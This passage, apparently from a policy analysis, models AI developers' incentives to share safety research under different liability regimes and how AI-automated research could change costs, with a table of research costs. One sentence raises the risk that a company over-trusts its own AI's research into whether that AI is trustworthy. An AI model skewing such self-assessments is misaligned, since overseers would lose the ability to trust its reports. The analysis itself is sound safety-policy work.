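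Sharing safety knowledge therefore helps in this model, even though developers cancel out about a quarter to a third of the benefit by racing faster. Sharing can also serve a developer's own interest, because a rival's catastrophe would destroy its business too. The five-developer example lacks this incentive because accidents there harm only outsiders. Real developers face both kinds of danger, and they may have more reason to share research on keeping AI under control than research on preventing fraud, provided their leaders take the risk of losing control seriously.

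Gan assumes each developer always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, so the model can't show whether sharing would lead developers to do less safety research themselves. Such free-riding would make sharing less beneficial than these figures suggest.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems may make safety research much cheaper. Delaney and colleagues describe an early example in which OpenAI's former safety team used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons did in a smaller model, GPT-2. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with much more safety research over time, and thought developers would be especially well placed to do this research because they can use their own unreleased models.

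In the five-developer example, lowering the project's cost would change who is willing to pay for it. The method saves $40 million for a developer that can pay all its damages, $10 million for one that can pay only $10 billion, and nothing for one that isn't liable.

| Cost of the research | Developers can pay in full | Each can pay only $10bn | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Worthwhile only if they split the cost | Not worthwhile, even jointly | Nobody pays |
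| $30m | Each would pay for it alone | Worthwhile only if they split the cost | Nobody pays |
| $5m | Each would pay for it alone | Each would pay for it alone | Nobody pays |

Cheaper research could also make sharing methods less important. If a project cost $30 million, five developers that could pay in full might each do it separately. They would spend $150 million to prevent $200 million of harm when one project would have been enough, but every system would still get the method. If the project cost $5 million, the duplication would hardly matter.

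This assumes that the total cost falls, not just the cost of producing ideas. If AI systems generated a thousand promising methods, people would still have to find out which ones worked, and that could be the expensive part. A company might also trust its own AI's safety research too readily, especially research on whether that AI was trustworthy.

Automation may speed up capability research as well. Gan assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the race, while safety research gains nothing from more capable models. This is probably too pessimistic about safety, because AI can already help with it. But developers have a stronger commercial reason to use automated researchers on their products than on safety, so automation won't necessarily change how they divide their effort.

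Hazard findings and incident records would still be harder to replace than methods, because a developer with thousands of automated researchers could rediscover a rival's training technique but could not reconstruct a failure recorded only in that rival's logs.
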